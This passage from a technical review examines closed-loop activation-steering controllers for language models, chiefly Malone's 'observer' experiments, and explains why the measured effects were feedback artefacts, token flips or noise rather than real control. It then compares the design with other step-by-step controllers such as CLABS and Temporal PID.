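| above 0.85 | critical | 0.75 | 6 tokens |

During a hold, the controller keeps the scale fixed and ignores the thresholds. The scale does not depend on how far the score is above a threshold, so scores of 0.56 and 0.84 get the same response. Control engineers call this a bang-bang controller, and the February version uses that term. The April version calls the same design proportional, which does not fit a rule with three fixed scales.

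Malone ran the controller three times on Qwen2.5-7B, changing only the scales. Each run used the prompt about how aeroplanes fly, greedy decoding and 160 tokens. The controller acted at the eighth layer from the end.

| Warning scale | Average divergence | Average score | Warnings | Tokens in a hold | Stable tokens | Duty cycle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.714 | 0.535 | 24 | 69 | 67 | 57.5 |
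| 0.70 | 0.703 | 0.530 | 22 | 66 | 72 | 55.0 |
| 0.40 | 0.784 | 0.593 | 33 | 97 | 30 | 80.6 |

No run reached the critical threshold, so the controller never used its critical scales or its six-token hold. The sweep therefore compares only the three warning scales. The runs at 0.90 and 0.70 were nearly alike. At 0.40, the controller triggered about 40 to 50% more often, and the average divergence rose instead of falling. Malone concludes that strong damping creates some of the instability it is supposed to remove.

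Malone argues that the sawtooth occurs because scaling shortens the hidden state, which can lower the divergence and make the controller stop intervening.

In the table, the run at 0.70 has 22 warnings and 66 hold tokens, which add up to 88, or 55.0% of 160. Each warning therefore led to four scaled tokens. If the controller triggered at token 10, it scaled tokens 11 to 14 and made its next decision at token 14, from a state that it was still scaling.

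A controller that stopped scaling after every intervention and triggered again at once would scale four tokens out of five, a duty cycle of 80%. The run at 0.40 had a duty cycle close to 80% but did not follow this pattern. Eight of its unscaled tokens came in a row, which leaves too few to separate all 33 interventions. At least nine times, the controller triggered again without stopping, so the score was still above the threshold while the scaling was on.

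### Whether a shorter state lowers the signal

If the controller multiplies every state in the window by 0.4, the composite score barely changes. The divergence compares the newest state with a prediction from the states before it, and divides the difference by the average length of the two. The prediction, the newest state and the difference between them all become 0.4 times as long, so the ratio stays the same. The cosine distance depends only on angles, and the other three terms of the composite score measure how power or variation is distributed, so they don't depend on overall size either. The small penalty in the regression does depend on size, but it is negligible for hidden states with a length of about 100.

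A lower norm alone therefore cannot lower the signal. A change of scale, however, raises it. Suppose the prediction would have been perfect, and the controller starts multiplying by s at this token. The prediction has the natural length n, while the actual state has length s × n, so:

relative distance = (n − sn) / (½n + ½sn) = 2(1 − s) / (1 + s)

When the controller stops intervening, the predicted vector is short and the actual state is long, which gives the same result as when it starts. Most of the effect is gone one token after the controller starts or stops, because the fitted matrix turns a shorter input into a shorter prediction.

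Malone's predictions, however, were typically about 50 degrees off, and a change of scale adds less to an error that is already large. The following figures are idealised calculations from the published formula, not measurements:

| Warning scale | Added relative distance, perfect prediction | Added divergence, perfect prediction | Added divergence, prediction 50 degrees off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
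| 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.21 |

The jumps in the last column may explain why the two milder runs in the sweep behaved alike and the strongest one did not. Divergence has a weight of 0.7 in the score, and the controller averages over three tokens, so the strongest run's jump of 0.21 raises the average score by about 0.05 for three tokens. The scores in these runs averaged 0.53 to 0.59, and the default threshold is 0.55, so an extra 0.05 can often decide whether the controller triggers. At a scale of 0.70 the jump adds about 0.01, and at 0.90 less than 0.001. This evidence is weak because each setting had one run and the three runs produced different texts.

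The hold also keeps the controller from reacting to one of the two jumps. The jump when scaling starts occurs at the first scaled token, during the hold, when the controller does not apply its thresholds. By the next decision, three tokens later, that token has dropped out of the average. The jump when scaling stops occurs outside any hold and can trigger the controller again.

Malone is therefore probably right that disengaging the controller makes the signal spike, which causes the controller to re-engage. But Malone's explanation for why it disengages does not fit the formula. The controller more likely disengaged because the text at that point produced a low score, perhaps after the scaling had changed the wording. Some of the switching would also have happened without feedback, because ordinary fluctuation often moves the score across a threshold so close to its average.

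One of the April runs, on Qwen3-1.7B, is a rough check because scaling at that model's last layer cannot change the text. With a warning scale of 0.90, Malone measured an average divergence of 0.765 in shadow mode and 0.768 with the controller active.

### A signal that does shrink

Malone's explanation would hold for a signal that measures size. *observer* also logs layer volatility, the average distance between the hidden states of successive tokens. In the run at 0.40, Malone found volatility of 85 to 120 on unscaled tokens and 33 to 55 on scaled ones. The controller's own multiplication accounts for nearly all of this drop, since multiplying 85 to 120 by 0.4 gives 34 to 48. Malone instead took the lower band as a sign that scaled states move through a more constrained space.

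*observer* converts volatility into a stability score, 1 / (1 + volatility). The score rose from about 0.01 to between 0.019 and 0.029 under scaling. A controller that used it as its signal would record an improvement whenever it shrank the state, regardless of what the model was writing.

The same problem affects a smaller observation, that volatility climbed from 55 to 98 during the eight unscaled tokens. Malone describes this as the model stiffening as it settles. Volatility is an average over a sliding window, and the window still held scaled states after the controller stopped scaling. As those states dropped out one by one, the average would have climbed in this way even if the model had not changed.

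### Two small loops

The effect of measuring after acting is easiest to see when nothing else can change. Suppose the natural reading x, the value without any intervention, always lies 1 above the setpoint r. The controller adds an action u, reads the sum, and sets its next action from that reading:

y = x + u

next u = −K (y − r)

With K = 0.5 and K = 1, the loop runs as follows:

| Token | Action, K = 0.5 | Reading above setpoint | Action, K = 1 | Reading above setpoint |
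|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.375 | 0.625 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.313 | 0.688 | 0 | 1 |

When the gain K is between 0 and 1, the action settles at −K / (1 + K) and leaves an error of 1 / (1 + K), which is more than half of the original error. At K = 0.5, for example, the action settles at −1/3 and two thirds of the error remains. At K = 1, the action alternates forever between 0 and −1, because an action of −1 removes the error completely and the controller, measuring zero error, then withdraws the action at the next token. Above K = 1, the swings grow.

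The oscillations calculated earlier for late responses arise because an action changes what the model does at the next token. Here the action does not change the natural reading, and the oscillation comes only from the hook writing before it reads. If the hook reads first, the reading is always 1 above the setpoint, the action is always −K, and K = 1 removes the error.

A threshold rule produces the sawtooth. Let the natural reading be 1.0 at every token, let the action lower it to 0.6, and let the controller trigger above 0.7 and hold for three tokens:

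| Token | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | off | on | on | on | off | on | on | on | off |
| Reading | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

At token 3 the hold ends with a reading of 0.6, so the controller turns the action off, and at token 4 it measures the natural value of 1.0 again. The action is on for three tokens and off for one, although it was needed throughout. A log of this run would make the model appear to relapse repeatedly. A longer hold makes the switching less frequent but cannot end it. With a six-token hold, the action is on for six tokens and off for one.

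If the controller turns the action off only when the reading falls below 0.5, the action stays on at token 3, where the reading is 0.6. That release threshold doesn't work for every natural reading, though. If the natural reading were 0.8, the action would lower the reading to 0.4, the controller would turn the action off, and the cycle would start again. To prevent the cycle for every natural reading, the gap between the two thresholds must be at least as large as the action's effect on the reading. That effect is 0.4 here, so the release threshold would have to be 0.3 or lower.

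### Reading before or after the change

A pre-intervention reading removes both cycles. It also gives the controller what it needs to choose a correction, which is the state as it would be without a push at this token. However, it does not show whether the push had the intended effect. Suppose the controller sets a correction of 1, and something reduces it to 0.3. The remaining error is 0.7, but the reading is the same at the next token, so the controller sets the same correction again and never makes up the difference.

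A post-intervention reading does contain the shortfall, provided that the controller adjusts its previous action instead of calculating a new one from scratch:

next u = u − K (y − r)

With K = 0.5 and a push that produces only 30% of the requested change, the error falls by 15% per token, leaving about 20% of it after ten tokens. This is integral control, so it can cause windup, as well as overshoot when the response is delayed.

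Corrections made after the push can cause such a shortfall. Eshraghi and colleagues rescale every steered state to its original length. In the three-number example, adding 2v raises the projection from 3.6 to 5.6. Rescaling to the original length of 3.74 gives about (2.10, −0.66, 3.02), with a projection of 3.68, so the push of 2 raises the projection by only 0.08. The loss is this large because the state already points almost entirely along v. It would usually be much smaller in a state with thousands of entries, but a controller that measures only before the push would not detect the loss, whatever its size.

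In a different part of *observer*, the engine that compares steered with unsteered runs, Malone justifies capturing the state after the intervention by pointing out that later layers receive that state. This order is right for studying an intervention's downstream effects, but the argument does not apply to deciding whether the next intervention is necessary.

A reading taken before or after the push, at the layer where the controller acts, does not show whether the push changed the model's behaviour. If the hook adds αv, where v is a unit vector, and then reads the projection on v, the reading rises by α regardless of what the rest of the model does. When Malone halved the last hidden state of Qwen3-1.7B, a reading taken after the change would have been half as large, yet the generated text was identical.

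Erramilli (2026), in *ObserverBench*, works out how far a loop can mislead in this way. The setting is a hidden state that a controller edits repeatedly along one direction, using an estimate of some target property. Each edit moves the estimate by an amount proportional to g_E and the property itself by an amount proportional to g_T. If the loop is stable, the reported error shrinks towards zero, and the true error approaches:

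remaining true error = (1 − g_T / g_E) × initial reported error − initial mismatch

Suppose the initial mismatch, which is the difference between the property and its estimate before the first edit, is zero and the estimated error starts at 1. If the property responds half as strongly as its estimate, the controller brings the estimated error to zero while the actual error is still 0.5. If the property does not respond at all, the actual error stays at 1. Classifier directions carry this risk because, as Xun found, they are excellent for reading a property but nearly useless for steering it.

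Erramilli tested the equation on small two-layer transformers, editing the state after the first layer so that every edit passed through the second. Across 12 separately trained models, the predicted final error correlated with the actual error at 0.952 and had the right sign in 96.0% of conditions. Each trial edited one state 15 times rather than running a loop across tokens, and Erramilli does not claim that the result extends to large models.

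### How earlier actions reach a later reading

Reading before the change removes the current token's action from the signal. Actions at earlier tokens can still affect it, and the layer where the controller reads determines how. For a controller that acts on the output of one layer only:

| Where the controller reads | Its action at this token | Earlier actions through the cache | Earlier actions through the chosen tokens |
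|---|---|---|---|
| below the acting layer | no | no | yes |
| at the acting layer, before the change | no | no | yes |
| at the acting layer, after the change | yes | no | yes |
| above the acting layer | yes | yes | yes |
| next-token probabilities | yes | yes | yes |

The cache column follows from the order of computation. Changing the output of layer 20 affects only the keys and values of the layers above it, while the reading taken at layer 20 before the intervention depends only on layers 1 to 20. Earlier actions can therefore affect that reading only by changing a generated word. If a controller acts at several layers, this is true only at the lowest one.

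Programmers can test their hooks by comparing a steered run with an unsteered one. The pre-intervention readings should be identical, apart from rounding, until the runs first produce different tokens. If the readings differ earlier, the hook is reading after it writes, or an old altered state has stayed in memory.

Signals that cover several tokens often fail in the latter way. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) added a vector to one token's hidden state at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B and measured the same layer again at the next token. The signal compared how often each sparse autoencoder feature was active over a four-token window with how often it was active in a reference collection of texts. Morise tested 200 samples at four positions under two conditions. In one, the next token came from a prepared text, and in the other, the model chose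 it under the intervention.

In both conditions, the next reading depended on the strength of the push almost exactly as the reading at the pushed token had. The window at the next token still contained the edited state, which can make the push seem to have a lasting effect on the model. Morise therefore concludes that the true carry-over is small. With the prepared text, it should be zero at this layer, since the next token was fixed in advance and the edit never entered the lower layers. The result was similar when the model chose its own token, which suggests that replacing one word hardly changed the next reading, at least for this signal.

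When a controller averages over a window of n tokens, an altered state stays in the window for n − 1 more tokens. That is seven tokens for the eight-token window that led to the divergence in *observer*. A controller that reads each state before altering it also has to store the unaltered states in its window. Otherwise, the average includes the controller's own edits, which brings back the direct loop.

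Above the acting layer, the cache can carry an edit's effect to later tokens even when no word changes. In *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a study of how language models choose between equally valid numbers, an edit just before the answer left the first digit at 1 but changed the number from 17 to 15. The hook was no longer active by then, and both runs processed the same digit 1, so the difference had to come from the stored keys and values. On another prompt, the edit shifted the preference but the answer remained 17. Vitenko's comparison on fixed text found almost no effect through the cache when the pushes were sparse. The cache therefore seems to matter more when later tokens depend heavily on the edited one, as the second digit of a number depends on the position just before it.

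In April, Malone compared different layers for the controller to act on, while keeping the measurement at the last layer. When the controller acted one or two layers lower, the measurement included the effect of the current push and could also include the effects of earlier ones.

### Breaking the loop

If the hook adds αv and the signal is the projection on a unit direction u, subtracting α(v · u) from the post-intervention reading gives the reading before the intervention. In the three-number example, where u and v are the same, 5.6 − 2 gives 3.6. If the hook multiplies the state by 0.4, dividing by 0.4 recovers the original. Subtraction fails if the program also rescales or clamps the state. After the rescaling described above, subtracting 2 from 3.68 would give 1.68, less than half of the true 3.6. Storing the reading before the hook changes the state is safer and takes no extra computation.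 The lengths that *observer* logs before and after scaling are not enough to recompute the divergence, and Malone says the online controller intentionally keeps using the altered state.

If the controller measures at a layer before the one it modifies, the reading cannot include the current push, even if a programmer gets the order of operations inside the hook wrong. However, the property must already be readable at that earlier layer, and the reading does not show whether the push worked. To check that, a program can log a second reading from a layer after the modified one, without using it in the control decision.

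A controller can use one threshold to start acting and another to stop, a technique engineers call hysteresis and use widely against noise as well as feedback. *Eureka* (2026) applies it to a system of AI agents for scientific work, which must decide whether to keep a specialised agent or return to a generic one. With a single threshold, small errors in the estimated benefit can make the system switch back and forth. The paper derives a limit on the number of switches when there are two thresholds. It also cites minimum dwell times, the equivalent of a hold, as another long-established remedy.

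A gap between two thresholds suppresses repeated triggering when a noisy signal hovers near the limit, but it also shifts the point at which the system responds. *The ASD2 Chip for the Upgrade of the ATLAS MDT Chamber Readout* (2026) describes a chip for a particle detector at CERN in which a 4-bit setting controls this gap, and any setting above zero changes the effective trigger threshold.

In steering, too large a gap makes the controller stop too late. In the threshold example, a gap of 0.4 exactly offsets the action's effect, so the controller stops when the natural reading falls below 0.7. With a gap of 0.6, it would stop only when the natural reading fell below 0.5, so it would keep steering text that no longer needed it. Choosing the right gap therefore requires knowing the size of the action's effect, which may vary from token to token.

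**Smaller steps.** In the proportional example, the controller settles for any K below 1. At K = 0.25 it settles quickly but leaves 80% of the error, a trade-off that Nguyen and colleagues also note for steering across layers. For a bang-bang controller, a smaller step means a milder fixed action. For *observer*, raising the warning scale from 0.40 to 0.70 would cut the idealised jump in divergence from 0.21 to 0.04, and the duty cycle in the sweep was about 26 percentage points lower at 0.70. But a milder action may be too weak to change the text as intended.

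Malone suggests using shadow mode to choose thresholds before activating the controller. Shadow mode measures the signal on unsteered text, but an active controller changes the text and therefore its own later readings, so the thresholds may need to be recalibrated with steering switched on. For example, if a controller is meant to steer the 20% of tokens with the lowest alignment and the readings are normally distributed, the threshold belongs 0.84 standard deviations below the average. If steering then raises the average by 0.3 standard deviations, only about 13% of tokens fall below the threshold, and the controller steers about two thirds as many tokens as intended.

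Eshraghi and colleagues avoid this by calibrating every rule while steering is active. On 100 held-out examples, they adjust one parameter of each rule (the baseline probability for CLABS, the threshold for the others) until the rule steers the intended share of tokens. On new prompts, the share steered by each method stayed within 4 percentage points of its target. With a target of 50%, CLABS steered between 48% and 52% of tokens across the two models and three tasks.

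Each budget, variant and combination of gains needed its own calibration, because each changes the steered text differently. A controller can also steer the right share of tokens while still switching on and off in a sawtooth. Repeatedly steering four tokens and skipping one gives the same 80% duty cycle as steering a single unbroken stretch of 80% of the tokens, so a log should count the switches as well as the steered tokens.

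## Testing whether the controller does anything

A controller can take its readings in the right order and steer the intended share of tokens without changing the text. This failure won't show up in the controller's log, which records its decisions but not their effects. In one of Malone's April experiments, the controller triggered and scaled hidden states as designed but did not affect the model's output. Detecting this requires running the same model without the controller, and most of the work is making sure the two runs differ in nothing else.

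### Shadow runs and active runs

An active run applies the scale the controller chooses, while a run in shadow mode only logs it. Any difference between the two runs should then come from the controller.

The February results lacked this comparison, as Malone acknowledged in April. Three scale settings produced three different wrong explanations of flight, and Malone concluded that the controller's strength determines which explanation the model settles on. But any disturbance might have led the model to one of several popular misconceptions, whatever the controller's strength. In the April version, Malone concedes that the result might reflect how Qwen2.5 responds to scaling, or the particular prompt and seed.

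Malone's undated project introduction, *Runtime Control for Language Models*, lists zero critical events and a peak duty cycle of 80.6% as evidence of control, but neither figure measures the controller's effect. The duty cycle only measures how often the controller acted. The average score in those runs was far below the critical threshold, so the absence of critical events means little without a shadow run.

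In April, Malone ran the comparison on Qwen3-1.7B with one prompt, a request for a sourdough recipe, and five seeds. Every action in the table was applied at the last layer, and a lower divergence was supposed to be better:

| Action | Divergence, shadow | Divergence, active |
|---|---|---|
| scale the state by 0.90 or 0.75 | 0.765 | 0.768 |
| add a random direction | 0.6732 | 0.6728 |
| push back towards a running average of recent states | 0.6732 | 0.6547 |
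| push back towards a reference from the first tokens | 0.6732 | 0.6537 |

With scaling, the shadow runs had 8 warnings and the active runs had 7, and each set had 1 critical reading. The final normalisation cancels the scaling, so different wording cannot explain the difference of 0.003. It probably came from the controller reading its own scaling, or from rounding.

The two shadow averages, 0.765 and 0.6732, differ by 0.09, although Malone describes the second experiment as a return to the setup of the first. Something must have changed between them, and the paper does not explain what. This difference is nearly five times the largest improvement in the table, so an active run needs to be compared with a shadow run from the same batch of experiments. Comparing it with an older shadow average could have shown a large gain or loss even if the controller had no effect.

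Random pushes changed words on most seeds, but some runs improved and others got worse, and the average hardly moved. They are a useful control for the directed pushes in the last two rows because they show how much change comes from disturbing the model at all. However, a single random direction is a weak control. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the open model OLMo towards and away from a type of story event labelled social, with 100 matched seeds per condition. At the two highest strengths, a random direction alone lowered the rate of such events by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. The intended direction still beat it by 24 and 34 points, but an effect of five points would have been hard to interpret. Testing several random directions would show how much these accidental effects vary.

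### Starting both runs from the same state

If each run processes the prompt separately, the runs can differ slightly before the controller has done anything. *observer*'s intervention engine therefore runs the prompt once and stores the KV cache, the scores for the first new token and the hidden state at the chosen layer. It then gives each run its own full copy of the cache. Each run appends keys and values, so with a shared cache the steered run could alter what the unsteered one reads.

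The program also logs a fingerprint, computed from statistics of the first layer's keys, to check whether two runs began from the same cache. The fingerprint detects a different prompt but not every kind of contamination. A change made at layer 20 affects only the keys and values of the layers above it, so two caches could have the same fingerprint but differ from layer 21 upwards. Including statistics from every layer would detect these differences too.

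Two runs that start identically can still differ in their later arithmetic. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the differences mostly don't come from graphics processors adding in an unpredictable order, a common explanation that Malone gives as one reason for the shared cache. The company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on one processor and got identical results every time. The results did change with the batch size, the number of texts that the processor handles together. An experimenter who runs the shadow text alone and the steered text in a batch of eight has therefore introduced a second difference.

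In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) compared texts generated in batches with a reference that doesn't depend on batch size. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B chose a different token from the reference at 0.48% of steps. If that rate held at every token, about 54% of 160-token texts would differ from the reference somewhere, even without a controller.

The number format can also change a model's output. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), over 90% of a 7-billion-parameter model's answers diverged between configurations in the common 16-bit format BF16, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic. The two runs being compared therefore need the same format, batch size and type of processor.

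It is still worth running shadow mode twice and comparing the two texts. In February, Malone found that repeated greedy runs of Qwen2.5-7B matched token for token in more than 95% of trials. Up to one comparison in twenty may therefore differ without any steering, so showing that the controller changes the text requires a higher rate of differences than that.

If the program samples its tokens, the runs should also share a random seed. Malone noticed that this can hide a small effect, because the same random number often picks the same token from two slightly different sets of probabilities. The paper suggests using different seeds instead, but then two unsteered runs would also produce different texts. Comparing the probabilities directly, while both runs still have the same text, would detect the shift without that noise.

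### Counting interventions and changed tokens

Counting the controller's interventions and the tokens they changed shows whether it affected the output, which an average over whole runs cannot show. If the controller never intervened, something else caused any difference in the results. If it intervened often but changed no tokens, its action either isn't reaching the output or is too weak to change it.

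In Malone's tests, counting the interventions showed that the controller did not cause the apparent gain of 1.7 standard deviations from acting one layer earlier. It had intervened only once, which could not have improved five texts.

The second count is easy to misread because one early change can make every later token differ. Chu and colleagues therefore count only the steps up to the first difference. A test of a controller can do the same and report, for each pair of runs, whether the text changed and which token was the first to differ.

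The same caution applies to comparisons of probabilities. In the February runs that scaled hidden states by 0.4, Malone found that the steered model was often more confident than the unsteered one:

| Token | Probability of the top token, unsteered | Probability of the top token, scaled by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.221 | 0.870 |
| 20 | 0.381 | 0.906 |
| 40 | 0.695 | 0.9999 |

Malone took this as a sign that the model had settled into a different but stable course. But only 5.6% of the tokens in the two texts matched, so the table mostly compares predictions for different sentences. A model's predictions are nearly certain in the middle of a set phrase and much less certain at the start of a new idea. Testing whether scaling makes the model more confident would require feeding both runs the same text.

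### One token at a near-tie

Only pushing against drift gave an improvement that passed these checks. At each step, the controller subtracted a reference from the current hidden state and pushed the state in the direction opposite to the difference. Using the running average as the reference lowered the average divergence by 2.74%, about a tenth of the standard deviation between seeds. Using the fixed reference lowered it by another 0.001.

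Nearly all of this came from one seed. Malone followed that run token by token and found that the controller's first intervention, at token 7, replaced a space with the word "Use". The unsteered text was a fragment of a numbered list ("1. Prepare 2. Mix"), while the steered text became a recipe with quantities of flour and water. On seeds where the unsteered text was already coherent, the controller intervened repeatedly without changing any of the text.

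To change the text from the last layer, a push has to overturn the model's choice of token. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give the exact condition under greedy decoding. Let z be the score of each token before a disturbance and Δz the change that the disturbance makes. A rival token v overtakes the leading token when:

Δz(v) − Δz(leader) > z(leader) − z(v)

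The right side is the leader's margin. Suppose the leader scores 12.00 and its rival 11.95. A push that raises the rival by 0.04 and lowers the leader by 0.02 changes the gap by 0.06, which is enough to put the rival ahead. If the rival scored 7, the same push would leave the leader ahead.

Du and colleagues tested this by running TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, in two 16-bit number formats. The texts differed on 59 of 100 mathematics prompts. At the measured step, the median margin was about 0.00001 where the texts diverged and 5.9 where they agreed. The top two tokens were exactly tied in 30 of the 59 diverging cases. The accumulated rounding error inside the model was no larger in the group that diverged. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) found a median margin of 0.125 at the first token that differed between processor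 types. At that margin, the top token is only about 13% more probable than the second.

A small push in the right place can therefore redirect the whole text. Malone calls this branchpoint hijacking and concludes that the controller occasionally sent the text down another path but stabilised nothing. On this account, the quality of the new path had nothing to do with the controller. This explanation fits the traces well, but *observer* did not log the margin between the top two tokens, so the near-tie at token 7 is an inference. Malone's pushes were also much larger than rounding errors, so they could have changed the top token even without a near-tie.

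The improvement in the signal may not reflect the better recipe. The divergence rises at the boundaries between numbered items, and the unsteered text was little more than a bare numbered list. Replacing that list with longer instructions could lower the average divergence regardless of their quality.

### Separate hooks and two-sided logs

Acting one layer earlier had appeared to help because the active runs were measured at the second-last layer and the shadow runs at the last. The gain disappeared once Malone used separate hooks for reading and writing and kept the reading at the last layer. An experimenter who moves the measurement to another layer has to move it for the shadow runs too.

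The writing hook should log the state just before and just after it makes its change. This confirms that the software did what the experimenter intended. In February, Malone compared the total power of the hidden state, which grows with the square of its length. Scaling by 0.4 should reduce the power by a factor of 1/0.16, or 6.25, and the logs showed a factor of about 6. (Unlike the other spectral figures from February, the total doesn't depend on the order of the entries.)

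This kind of check tests the hook but not its effect on the model's output, so the log also needs the next-token probabilities, or at least the margin between the top two candidates. Malone planned to add the margin and the entropy to the log after the April experiments.

### Several seeds, several prompts

Repeating the experiment with other seeds showed that the improvement from the drift-opposing push came from a single run. The improvement also fails a paired t-test, which takes the difference between the active and shadow runs for each seed and divides the average difference by its standard error. If one run improves by any amount d and the other n − 1 runs don't change, the average and the standard error are both d/n, so the ratio is always 1. With five pairs, the conventional 5% level requires a ratio of at least 2.78, so an improvement in only one run is never significant, whatever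 its size.

Five seeds are also few for a simpler test that counts only whether each pair improved or got worse. If the controller did nothing useful, each pair would be as likely to improve as to get worse, and all five would change in the same direction 6.25% of the time. With six pairs, this would happen 3.1% of the time. The checklist in *observer*'s repository calls for at least three seeds, an average with a confidence interval instead of the best run, and publication of the raw results. The last two are good rules, but three seeds are too few to establish an effect of the size Malone was looking for.

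More seeds help only if they produce different unsteered texts. Under greedy decoding, every shadow run from the same prompt produces the same text, barring numerical nondeterminism, so new seeds change only the random push. Testing whether the result depends on the text then requires new prompts. The controller comparisons on Qwen3-1.7B all used the sourdough prompt.

Malone also tried a second model, TinyLlama, with the same configuration. The model wrote usable text on three of the five seeds. On each of those three, the controller intervened nine or ten times and changed some tokens, and the divergence rose. On one seed it rose from 1.006 to 1.066, and the words in the output ran together without spaces. Malone concludes that pushes can change tokens in both models, but that the benefit seen in the sourdough recipe does not carry over.

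Three runs show that a flip can do damage, but not that flips usually do damage on TinyLlama. If each flip were as likely to help as to harm, all three would do harm one time in eight. The test would also need a better measure of quality than the average divergence, which was both the controller's input and the measure of its success. A controller meant to prevent errors should be judged by how many errors remain, as counted by people or a program not told which runs were steered.

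### Predicting which tokens a push can flip

If pushes work only at certain tokens, a controller might do better by pushing only at those tokens. Malone therefore tried to predict, from the readings at each step, whether a push would change the next token. The data came from pairs of shadow and active runs with the same model, prompt, seed and layers. A step counted as flippable if the two runs produced different tokens at that step.

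The first attempt, with its AUROC of 0.80, took its readings from the active runs, which gave away where the controller had acted. Malone removed this data leak by rebuilding the classifier with readings from the shadow runs only:

| Prompt | Pairs of runs | Tokens | AUROC on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| sourdough recipe | 12 | 576 | 0.82 |
| description of the water cycle | 5 | 240 | 0.86 |

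It was right to remove the leak, and to split the data by pairs so that neighbouring tokens from one text don't appear in both the training and test sets. But the results still rest on very little test data. Malone trained on 80% of the pairs and tested on the rest, which leaves one pair, or 48 tokens, for the water cycle.

The labels are a bigger problem. If two texts diverge at token 7 of 48, most of the next 41 tokens are labeled flippable, although the push may have flipped only one. Counting only the first difference, as Chu and colleagues do, would fix the labels but leave at most 17 positive examples in the data set.

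The readings that predicted flips also differed between prompts. One of the strongest measured how much the spectrum of recent hidden states changes when the program shuffles the tokens in its window. High values went with flips in the recipe and low values with flips in the description. Malone suggests that the model's hidden states move differently in different kinds of writing, but with so few pairs, the reversal could also be due to chance. Either way, a controller using that reading would need to account for the kind of text it was steering.

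For pushes at the last layer, a program can compute the labels directly. Only the final normalisation and the vocabulary scores come after the push, so the program can take each stored final state from a shadow run, add the push, redo those two calculations and check whether the top token changes. This labels every token correctly without generating new text. A controller could also do the calculation as it runs, in which case it wouldn't need a trained predictor.

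### How far the negative result reaches

The April experiments are convincing evidence that the tested design, which acted on the last layers of Qwen3-1.7B in response to the divergence signal, had no reliable effect. The finding that scaling has no effect at the last layer applies more generally. It should hold for any model that normalises its final state in the same way, because the normalisation cancels the scaling.

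The rest of the evidence is narrow, as one person computed it using one main model with 1.7 billion parameters, one prompt for the controller comparisons, five seeds, and one family of signals. It doesn't cover a controller that reads a projection chosen for a specific behaviour, as Eshraghi and colleagues' does, or one that acts in the middle of a larger model. Malone reports testing scaling, random pushes and both kinds of drift-opposing push at each of the last three layers and at four strengths, and keeps the full record in the repository file RESEARCH_CONTROLLER.md. These 48 combinations all use the same signal and cover only those three layers.

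Malone discloses working alone, writing the software with AI assistants and having no formal training in machine learning. Malone also withdrew a headline claim, and so has little reason to exaggerate the failure. But bugs can hide a real effect. Both analysis errors Malone found had made the results look better than they were, and researchers tend to look harder for mistakes when a result changes under inspection than when it stays at zero. An independent run of the same code on another model would be a useful check.

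These tests don't explain the February sawtooth, because it appeared on a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, with scaling at the eighth layer from the end, where scaling does affect the text. Malone says the February result can't be confirmed or denied without a rerun using the new controls, but has no plans for one because token flips seem to be a more general phenomenon. The rerun would be small, with shadow runs, active runs at the three original scales, and runs that apply the same scaling at the same tokens on a fixed schedule, regardless of the signal. If the text changes just as much on the fixed schedule, the feedback contributes nothing. Another controller run, with readings taken before the scaling, would show whether the sawtooth depends on the order of reading and scaling.

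### Conditions for returning to the controller

Malone describes the controller work as paused and sets three conditions, any two of which would justify resuming it:

1. a predictor of flippable tokens on Qwen3-1.7B with a precision of at least 0.7, to replace the divergence as a trigger;
2. a layer where the effect of a push stays bounded instead of growing through the layers above;
3. a reading, taken before a flip, that predicts whether the new text will be better or worse.

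The predictor of flippable tokens has an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.86, which looks close to meeting the first condition but doesn't establish the required precision. Precision, the share of flagged tokens that are flippable, depends on how common flippable tokens are. A classifier with an AUROC of about 0.82 might catch half of the flippable tokens while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. If one token in ten is flippable, then out of 1,000 tokens it flags 50 correctly and 90 wrongly, a precision of 36%. If half of all tokens are flippable, the precision is 83%. Because the labels counted most tokens after a split as flippable, precision measured with them would be higher than a controller could achieve in use.

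Conditions 2 and 3 were still open in April. Malone planned to study the effect of layers by analysing existing runs, and the quality of flips with 30 new runs covering five kinds of prompt. The new runs would take about five minutes on the rented processor. The plan requires a reading that separates good flips from bad ones with an AUROC of at least 0.7.

A controller that met the conditions on flippable tokens and layers would know where a push has an effect and how to contain that effect, but not when the text needs changing. Only the third condition concerns quality, and a controller could return to active work without meeting it. In the conclusion, Malone does name a signal that tracks actual failures in the output as the central question for any third version, and rules out more tuning of the old design until the new experiments find something.

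## What tested controllers have achieved

Malone's negative result applies to one design. At least four other controllers measure and correct a model step by step as it generates, and all four have been compared with an unsteered model. CLABS, from Eshraghi and colleagues, makes prose less toxic, more fearful or sadder. Bharadwaj's controller shortens mathematical reasoning. Temporal PID, from Prokopiou and colleagues, changes the pitch or note length of generated music. CTRL-STEER, from *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, makes a robot arm move higher or faster.

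| Controller | Signal | Where and when it reads | Action | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLABS | projection at layer 16 | before the push, same token | fixed push, on or off | current error and a running average of errors set the probability of a push |
| Bharadwaj's | estimated probability that the reasoning is redundant | mean of 24 states at layer 20, about 11.5 tokens old on average | push with a strength of 0 to 0.4, and a lower sampling temperature | PID |
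| Temporal PID | mean of 32 autoencoder features at layer 10 | before the push, same token, according to the printed formulas | push with a strength of 0 to 3 | PID |
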